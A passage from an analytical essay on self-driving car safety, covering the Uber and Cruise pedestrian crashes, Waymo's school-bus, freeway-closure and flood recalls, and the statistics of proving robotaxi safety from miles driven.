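Both crashes can also be read mainly as failures of company safety practice, with the software's objectives playing a minor part. The evidence for this reading is strong in Uber's case. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors, and blamed both on an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, but investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked this operator's videos.

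Uber also knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators to watch for them using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing the street to people away from a crosswalk. A competent safety department would probably have noticed the contradiction.

The objective was flawed, even though management was the main cause of Herzberg's death. The one-second delay was tolerable only if an alert person was ready to brake, and a robotaxi has no such person. The objective was also a management decision, since people at Uber chose to value smooth driving over early braking.

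For Cruise, the evidence is thinner than the scandal suggests. Quinn Emanuel criticized what the company said after the crash, not how it designed the car, and both firms stated that Cruise's safety processes were outside the scope of their work. A company with excellent lawyers and honest executives could still have programmed its cars to pull over with someone underneath. The mislabelled map and the gap in the pull-over rule do suggest weak checking, but neither report explains why these errors weren't caught.

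Even if management is the real problem, replacing managers isn't a better remedy than demanding proof of safety, because pedestrians can't judge how well a robotaxi company is run, and neither can a regulator that relies on the company's assurances. A well-run developer would already have the test results and risk assessments needed for that proof.

### What happened to the companies

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, its cars carried two operators and drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Uber had removed the one-second delay, kept objects' histories when their labels changed, added jaywalking as a possible goal and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in false alarms, although that is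 weak evidence of how the new software would have behaved at 45 mph. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020.

On October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The cars kept driving with the same software, which is the situation described in the fourth premise. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly, according to Cruise, because the company had not disclosed the dragging at its first meeting with the agency. Cruise then paused its driverless operations and recalled its cars. Vogt resigned,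 nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Evidence that would have exposed the faults

Uber could have found the problem with its braking rule by arithmetic. A car travelling at 43 mph covers 63 feet in one second, and the limit meant it needed another 1.4 seconds to reach full braking force. A reviewer with the design documents but no test data could have asked what would happen if the operator was looking away.

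The changing labels were harder to find by reading the design, but Uber could have tested for them. It could have driven a car running its software at night towards one of the dummies it used for operator training, placed with a bicycle. Its cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so its records probably contained many jaywalkers. Engineers could have counted how often a person's label changed and checked whether the predicted path then became wrong.

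Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This shows that the situation could be simulated, though by then Uber's engineers knew which situation to simulate.

Quinn Emanuel describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, so the company's mileage had not revealed the danger. A review of the pull-over rule would have been far more useful. For each kind of collision, engineers could have listed where a person might be afterwards, including under the car, and checked whether the car would detect them before moving. They could then have put a dummy under a stationary car, set the software to register a side impact, and watched whether the car drove off. They could have done all this without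 foreseeing that a Nissan would throw a pedestrian into the next lane.

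## The same mistake across a whole fleet: school buses, road works and flooded roads

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco each involved one self-driving car. The fourth premise, that every car with the same software repeats the same mistake, has to be tested on a bigger fleet, and Waymo's is the obvious choice. In 2025 and 2026 its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes, and the company had to describe the defects in recall reports.

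### Atlanta, Austin and the first fix

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed near students getting off.

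NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 based on a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other cases were very likely. By December 1, the Austin school district had counted 20 citations against Waymo since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools knew of six cases, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

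Waymo's engineers found a cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. On October 30 the company decided to send out a fix before its next regular release, and the fix reached the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. On November 20 the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. GovTech quotes a letter from the district about a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district also counted five violations in November after Waymo had told it about software updates, according to a Reuters report cited in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been running the old software.

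Waymo refused to stop, and pointed to its overall safety record. On December 1, according to the district's police chief, one of its cars passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. That car should already have had the update meant to fix the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that four days later Waymo announced a recall, while maintaining that its recent fixes were sufficient. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because it covered the update they already had.

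### A rule about not blocking buses

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, determine that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The problem started with a release dated August 20, 2025, which went out widely in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, when a car stopped for a school bus, its software began to classify the car as blocking someone.

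A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a change to prediction can do this. Suppose passing a stopped school bus carries a penalty of 100 points, and waiting behind it carries a penalty of 300 points multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If the old prediction software estimates that probability at 10 per cent, the penalty for waiting is 30 and the car waits. If the new software estimates it at 50 per cent, the penalty for waiting is 150 and the car drives past the bus, even though the 100-point and 300-point values haven't changed.

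This case is best classified as a misinterpreted objective that a prediction error exposed. Prediction was partly at fault, because with perfect information the toy car would know that the bus was not trying to move, and would wait. But if a city bus really were stuck behind the car, perfect information would raise the penalty for waiting to 300, and the car would drive past the children anyway. The ranking was therefore wrong all along, and the old prediction software had hidden the mistake. Waymo's remedy fits this reading, since the updated software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying still for a school bus.

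Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the last on November 14. The Austin district had counted 19 before the one on December 1, so either at least seven had another cause or Waymo had not yet linked them to the defect.

### The remote worker's answer

On January 12, 2026, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video.

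The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside it. Then a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

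The car would presumably have stayed where it was if the remote worker in Michigan had answered "yes", so this looks like a case of false information about the scene, similar to a sensing error except that a person supplied it. The objective may have been fine. There may still be a design fault. If the car's software had recognised the stop arms and let the worker's answer overrule them, Waymo gave the worker too much authority. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker said "No" or what the software had detected.

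Remote assistance is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but here it introduced one. A wrong answer is one person's slip, so other cars don't automatically repeat it, but they all share the procedure that acts on the answer. Suppose staff receive 200 questions a day about school buses and wrongly answer "no" once in 500 times (both figures are invented). A car would then pass a stopped bus on staff advice every two or three days, and in a fleet ten times as large this would happen about four times a day. Getting a second opinion before any car passes a possible school bus would cause little disruption, because the car has already stopped.

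Two days later, the district reported another violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, after finding that most of the reported school-bus incidents took place after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the repair. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

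### Closed freeway lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about planned closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active road works. These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July.

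Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that month when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that the car sped up as they passed signs and lights, and that he thought they were going to die. He wrote that he had felt "utterly helpless" in an online post reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

Waymo again restricted freeway driving on May 19. It said its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid another hazard had a misinterpreted objective, while one that mistook the closed lane for an open one made a sensing error. Waymo said the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs, so a sensing error is the better explanation there. Its wording leaves both explanations possible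 for the seven Bay Area cars, which may not all have had the same fault.

The repair improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that this kind of help is harder to give on a freeway, because delays matter more at higher speeds. A car going 70 mph covers more than 1,000 feet in ten seconds. The car in Austin could wait for an answer because it was standing still.

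Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. Public freeway rides started to return at the end of July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). Waymo added freeways in Austin in September.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered the closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. Hawkins said the car had failed to detect some of an officer's hand signals, which would make the incident a sensing error.

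The California DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It also said an earlier restriction had not prevented the November incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

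Later that month Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 had entered closed freeway lanes since October 1. It dates three of these entries to November 9, three days after Waymo limited where its cars could go in order to keep them away from closures. The DMV cited only the incidents of November 5 and 6, so the three cars could be additional ones, which would mean the limits had already failed, or the Burlingame cars under a wrong date.

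### A flooded road

Of Waymo's recalls in this period, the one for flooded roads gives the strongest evidence of a faulty objective. On April 20, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Since the car detected the water, its sensors had largely worked. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, and software that gave this risk too much weight would behave this way. However, Waymo did not explain how the software weighed the two risks, so it may simply have lacked a requirement to stop.

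Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This did not change how the cars dealt with water, and Waymo was still working on a permanent repair. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

### Why the mistakes come in batches

Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta were running the same program, so they could make the same mistake in both cities. Human drivers sometimes make the same mistake together too. Five of them passed the school bus in Austin on January 12, and some may well have gone because the car in front did. But a driver who passes a bus in Austin has no effect on drivers in Atlanta.

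Suppose 1,000 vehicles a night drive past a lane closure, with a different layout each night, and an average of ten (1 per cent) enter the closed lane by mistake. If they are human drivers who make their mistakes independently, the number who enter on a given night will usually be between 4 and 16. If they are identical robotaxis, and each layout has a 1 per cent chance of confusing their software, all 1,000 will enter on about one night in 100 and none will enter on the other nights.

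Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, because two cars with the same software arrive in different lanes with different traffic around them. But sending 1,000 robotaxis past one closure is closer to one test than to 1,000. The number of different closures matters much more, and it grows slowly. If the software mishandles 1 per cent of layouts, a fleet still has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 different layouts without a mistake.

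Mistakes also arrive together because software does. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but none of those miles could have revealed the school-bus defect as Waymo describes it, since the August release caused it. The first case Waymo knows of was on September 22, only days after most of the fleet received that release. (That is also the date of the Atlanta incident, although Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, not one that stopped.)

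The fourth premise therefore holds, with the qualification that every car has the defect but only those that meet the right circumstances make the mistake. Waymo estimated that all of the recalled systems had the school-bus defect, but most of them probably never passed a stopped bus.

Shared software is also an advantage, because a fix can reach every car quickly. The school-bus repair reached more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and the flood restrictions reached the whole fleet on the day of the incident that prompted them. No road-safety campaign could change the habits of 3,000 drivers that quickly. In an ordinary recall, many owners never bring their cars in, but Waymo owns its cars and can update them itself.

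### Waymo's defence

Waymo's best argument is that none of this hurt anyone. It reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the November incidents on Route 101. It also pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a school bus, because their sensors were working normally. This is a reasonable point, since a robotaxi that creeps past a bus while tracking every child nearby may well be less dangerous than a distracted driver who never notices the bus.

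Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made its cars better than people around school buses. That may be true. On January 12 the Waymo car stopped when other drivers did not, and it requested help before moving. But checking the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers passed stopped buses in the same places. Waymo also cites its overall crash record, but that covers all kinds of driving, so it can't show how the cars compare with people around school buses.

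An absence of collisions is also weak evidence when there have been few chances to collide. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in the reported incidents: six in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area in May and 11 in the autumn. Even if none of these entries ended in a collision, the true risk could be as high as about one in eight per entry, far more than road workers would accept. That figure is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval and treats the entries as independent, which is a generous assumption.

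These cases therefore support the fourth premise much more strongly than the third, which requires severe harm. They show a fleet repeating dangerous behaviour, but they don't yet show any resulting injuries.

### What it takes to show that a fix works

Waymo changed its software or its operating rules in all three cases, and in all three it had further trouble.

| Problem | Systems recalled | First case Waymo reported | First remedy on all cars | Further trouble |
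|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | Violations from December 1 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 3,871 | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 11 entries from October 1 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | Service paused in two states in May |

Waymo tested the school-bus repair before releasing it and recorded the validation as successful. The repair may have done exactly what its engineers intended, but they aimed mainly to remove one cause of cars passing buses, and parents care about whether cars pass buses for any reason. The January violation happened because a remote worker gave a wrong answer, which no change to the ranking of priorities could have prevented.

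NHTSA found that most incidents came after the repair, but the periods before and after it differed in length. If there were 20 violations in the ten school weeks before a repair and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. The rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. The agency's notice shows that the repair did not eliminate the problem, but it gives neither the counts nor the miles needed to tell whether the repair helped.

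Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, which is very unlikely to be luck. In Austin alone, its cars received 20 citations in roughly the first 15 weeks of the school year, or about 1.3 a week. At that rate, they would have received about 27 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. By the same kind of calculation as for the freeway entries, the true rate is probably below one citation every seven school weeks.

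That reasoning assumes that Waymo's cars still meet as many school buses, and that the district still catches and cites them as often. Violations can also go uncited. The first case in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation, and the company found it by monitoring its cars. Publishing how many stopped buses its cars met each month, and how many they passed, would make Waymo's claim much more convincing.

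Even a good record of this kind applies only to the software that produced it, since a later release could make an old rule dangerous, as the August 2025 release did. A developer can guard against this by turning each known failure into a test that every new release must pass before it reaches the fleet. For school buses, the tests would need to include an ordinary stop, a priority vehicle waiting behind the car, and a wrong answer from remote staff.

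## What miles driven can and cannot prove

Waymo has answered complaints about school buses by pointing to its overall crash record, which now covers hundreds of millions of miles. A record that long is good evidence about common crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths, because only about one person dies for every 90 million miles driven on American roads.

### Three divided by the death rate

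Suppose a fleet has a probability R of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)^n, which is very nearly e^(−Rn) when R is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below R, the fleet needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate R would achieve it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−Rn) to 0.05 gives Rn = 3.0, so:

miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ R

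*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to driverless cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo now drives about 6 million miles a week, so it would take about 46 weeks.

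The latest full-year rate gives almost the same answer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 272 million miles. In between, the rate reached 1.38 in 2021. It also varies widely by state. A fleet would need about 190 million miles without a death to show that it beats New Mexico's rate of 1.59, and about 640 million to show that it beats Rhode Island's 0.47. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* puts the national rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which would require 294 million miles, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second.

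A fleet can be involved in a death and still be safer than human drivers, but it then needs more miles to show it.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed | At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ R | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ R | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ R | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ R | 705 million |

Kalra and Paddock's best-known figures are far larger because they concern small improvements. If a fleet's true death rate is λ, they estimate the miles needed to show that it is below the human rate R as:

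miles needed = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (R − λ)]²

In the formula, 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives the fleet an 80 per cent chance of passing the test if it really is safer. A fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but the fleet then has only an even chance of passing. A fleet only 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

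Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". That is still true of a fleet slightly better than human drivers, but not of one that is 80 per cent safer. Over 572 million miles, the safer fleet would average about 1.3 deaths and have an 87 per cent chance of two or fewer, which is few enough to pass. Waymo will probably have driven that far some time in 2027.

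### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates on a web page it updates every few months. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The page compares the crashes on those miles with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

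| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's main display gives only the percentages and the differences, but the counts can be calculated from them. It shows 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars had 3. The rates for each city suggest that two of these were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

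Three is a small count, so chance could easily have made it higher or lower. The usual way to allow for this is a Poisson interval, which assumes that crashes happen independently at a steady average rate. The 95 per cent interval for Waymo's true average over this distance runs from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes. If the average were 8.8, Waymo would have three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.6, Waymo would have three or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. Compared with 58, the interval represents a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. The injury figure is based on many more crashes, so its interval is narrower, at 79 to 85 per cent.

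The serious-injury figure also depends on police reports, which Waymo obtains through public records requests. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the report lists a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks the case as unknown if the report has not arrived. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

Small changes in the headline figure therefore mean little. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious crashes after about 170 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent after about 220 million. Working backwards from these figures suggests that the number of serious crashes stayed at about three while the number expected grew. One more serious crash would have made the June figure 93 per cent.

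Deaths are part of the serious-injury category, but Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national death rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be slightly short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

Waymo's results also differ by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 7 with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published table does not show how often the Waymo was the car in front, which matters because a car that brakes without good reason can cause a rear-end crash.

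### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark starts with state records of police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates and estimates of how far people drove there. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that collides with a human driver after 100 miles has done as well as either of them, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, counting vehicles instead of crashes raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. The national death rate lacks this adjustment, so it is a slightly harsh standard for a single fleet.

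Next, the researchers adjust for where in each city the cars drive. For example, if human drivers had 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and did a fifth of their driving downtown, their average would be 2.8. If the robotaxis did 70 per cent of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark for them would be 4.8. A fleet with 1 injury crash per million miles would be 64 per cent below the human average and 79 per cent below the fair benchmark.

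The benchmarks for real cities differ just as much. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. Most of the difference between Waymo's 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and its 71 per cent reduction in Phoenix therefore comes from the human rates. A company that expanded mainly into cities with dangerous traffic could increase its overall percentage reduction without improving its software.

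The adjustment for location leaves out some conditions. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the available mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match its trips to human driving by time of day. Waymo's five areas also get little snow, so neither its data nor the human data cover driving in snow.

### Evidence from researchers and insurers

Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It sorted crashes into eleven types and found that collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, as in the latest data. An earlier paper from the same team found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. That figure has barely changed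 while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, which is good evidence that the early result was not due to chance.

The insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims, which people make against whoever they think caused a crash. Claims therefore roughly measure fault, while Waymo's crash rates include every crash no matter who caused it. Waymo (2024) announced that its cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Swiss Re's human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles of driving.

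The comparison had plenty of human data but few Waymo claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, Insurance-Canada.ca reported. If two bodily injury claims represent a 92 per cent reduction, about 25 were expected, and the Poisson interval for the reduction runs from about 71 to 99 per cent. Swiss Re is not fully independent, since it worked with Waymo. Three of the six people who wrote its first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, had also worked on Waymo's crash-rate papers.

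*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study by other researchers, compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems with the mix for human drivers, using the crash reports that every company running these systems must file with NHTSA. The method doesn't require mileage data, so it works for companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. Its results agree with Waymo's in one respect: intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes each make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. A fleet would show this pattern for intersections if its intersection crashes fell by more than its other crashes.

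Outsiders who want to calculate Waymo's crash rate have to rely on the company for the mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts Waymo's crashes in the federal reports and divides them by a mileage estimated from the company's announcements. The result is 4.8 to 6.3 crashes per million miles in four cities. This is not comparable to the national human rate of 3.3, because companies must report the slightest contact that causes damage, while the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

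The early study *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) shows how much these definitions matter. It compared human ride-hailing drivers, test cars with safety drivers, and driverless cars in San Francisco, and found about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, depending on the group. All of these rates were several times the national rate of police-reported crashes. The study also covered only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise, far too few to compare serious injuries.

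### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla and Zoox also claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Both must file the same federal crash reports as Waymo, so anyone can count their reported crashes. Checking the claim would also require their driverless miles in each city and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets. Waymo publishes both kinds of data in files that researchers can download. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said he hoped other companies would do the same.

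Smaller fleets could produce useful figures on injury crashes fairly soon, but not on deaths. If each of Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would need more than five years to cover 272 million miles. Injury crashes are more common, and Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 per million miles. By the 3/R rule, a fleet there could show a lower rate with less than a million miles if it had no injury crashes, or with a few million if it had a few. Miles with a supervising human in the driver's seat are much weaker evidence, because the supervisor may have prevented some crashes.

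Waymo's results cannot substitute for missing figures from its competitors. The companies use different sensors and software, and Waymo and Cruise were operating on the same San Francisco streets when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

### Is the comparison fair?

The most obvious criticism is that Waymo does most of this analysis itself. Waymo replies that the crash counts come from mandatory reports, that NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look wrong, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's June update that the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions.

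Waymo still decides which crashes to count. It leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not list vehicles that nobody hit. This makes its figures comparable with police data, but Waymo's crash rate does not change if a robotaxi stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it. The rate also does not change when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus or drives into road works without hitting anything.

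Many crashes involving human drivers are also never reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises its injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The true share of unreported crashes probably varies between cities, and an earlier federal estimate was 25 per cent. But the serious-injury and airbag-deployment benchmarks include no such correction, and Waymo's reductions against them are at least as large.

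Robotaxis also drive some of their miles with nobody inside to injure. This probably explains part of the drop in injury crashes, but not most of it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they deploy are down by the same 82 per cent. An empty car can also hurt a pedestrian just as badly as an occupied one, and injury crashes with pedestrians are down by 93 per cent.

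Empty miles do make the benefit per trip smaller than the benefit per mile. If a robotaxi drives three empty miles to provide a five-mile ride, it covers eight miles where a private car would have covered five. At the published rates, the ride then carries 72 per cent less risk of an injury crash, not 82. A robotaxi trip that replaces a human-driven one could be more than five times as long before the risk was higher, but one that replaces a walk or a train ride adds risk however short it is. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it argues that its service could increase the total number of crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80 per cent.

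Critics also object to comparing a robotaxi with an average that includes drunk drivers. Potter reports that 11,904 of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024 died in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. Nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk, so there is no exact crash rate for sober drivers. A deliberately harsh estimate removes 30 per cent of the benchmark's crashes but none of its miles. That leaves about 41 serious-injury crashes, and Waymo's three are still 93 per cent fewer. Even if Waymo's true count were six, the reduction would be 85 per cent. Swiss Re made a related comparison with newer cars, whose drivers had fewer claims than average, and found that Waymo's advantage in bodily injury claims fell only from 92 to 90 per cent.

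Excluding freeways is a more serious limitation. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so the benchmark covers only surface streets. The 95 per cent figure is therefore not evidence of safety on freeways, where California has banned Waymo's driverless cars. A fleet that handles city intersections very well can still handle a lane closure at 65 mph badly.

Finally, the 271 million miles come from many different versions of the software. Waymo points out that researchers often combine products, as in studies of automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Splitting the record into short periods also leaves fewer crashes in each. But for common crashes, a few months are now enough. Subtracting the figures to March 2026 from those to June leaves about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had roughly 30 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 160.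 The recent software is clearly good at avoiding ordinary crashes. But for the same three months, the benchmark predicts only about eight serious-injury crashes and less than one death.

None of these criticisms comes close to explaining the whole difference in safety between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's cars have very probably been much safer per mile than people on the surface streets where they operate, at least up to June 2026. Waymo says this does not settle whether they are safe enough, which depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

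### When one fault causes many crashes

The Poisson interval and the 3/R rule both assume that crashes are independent, and fleet-wide errors break that assumption.

Suppose a faulty response to some rare event, such as a sudden dust storm, always causes m fatal crashes at once. If the events happen at a rate of T per mile, the fatal crash rate is R = m × T. A clean record of n miles shows only that T is below about 3/n, so R could be as high as 3m/n. The mileage needed becomes:

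miles needed ≈ 3m ÷ R

If each event causes ten fatal crashes, a fleet needs 2.7 billion miles without a fatal crash instead of 272 million. Ten is a hypothetical number, and nothing like this has happened to a robotaxi fleet. But groups of Waymo cars have entered the same closed freeway lanes, so a developer cannot assume that m, the number of fatal crashes per event, is 1.

A good average can also hide a fault that appears only in a situation the fleet has not yet encountered. If the car always killed someone in a situation that arises on average once in 500 million miles, a fleet that had driven 271 million miles would have a 58 per cent chance of never having encountered it. If the same software drove all of America's roughly three trillion miles a year, it would kill about 6,000 people a year this way. That is still far fewer than the 36,640 who died in 2025, so the fleet could have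 this terrible fault and still be much safer than human drivers.

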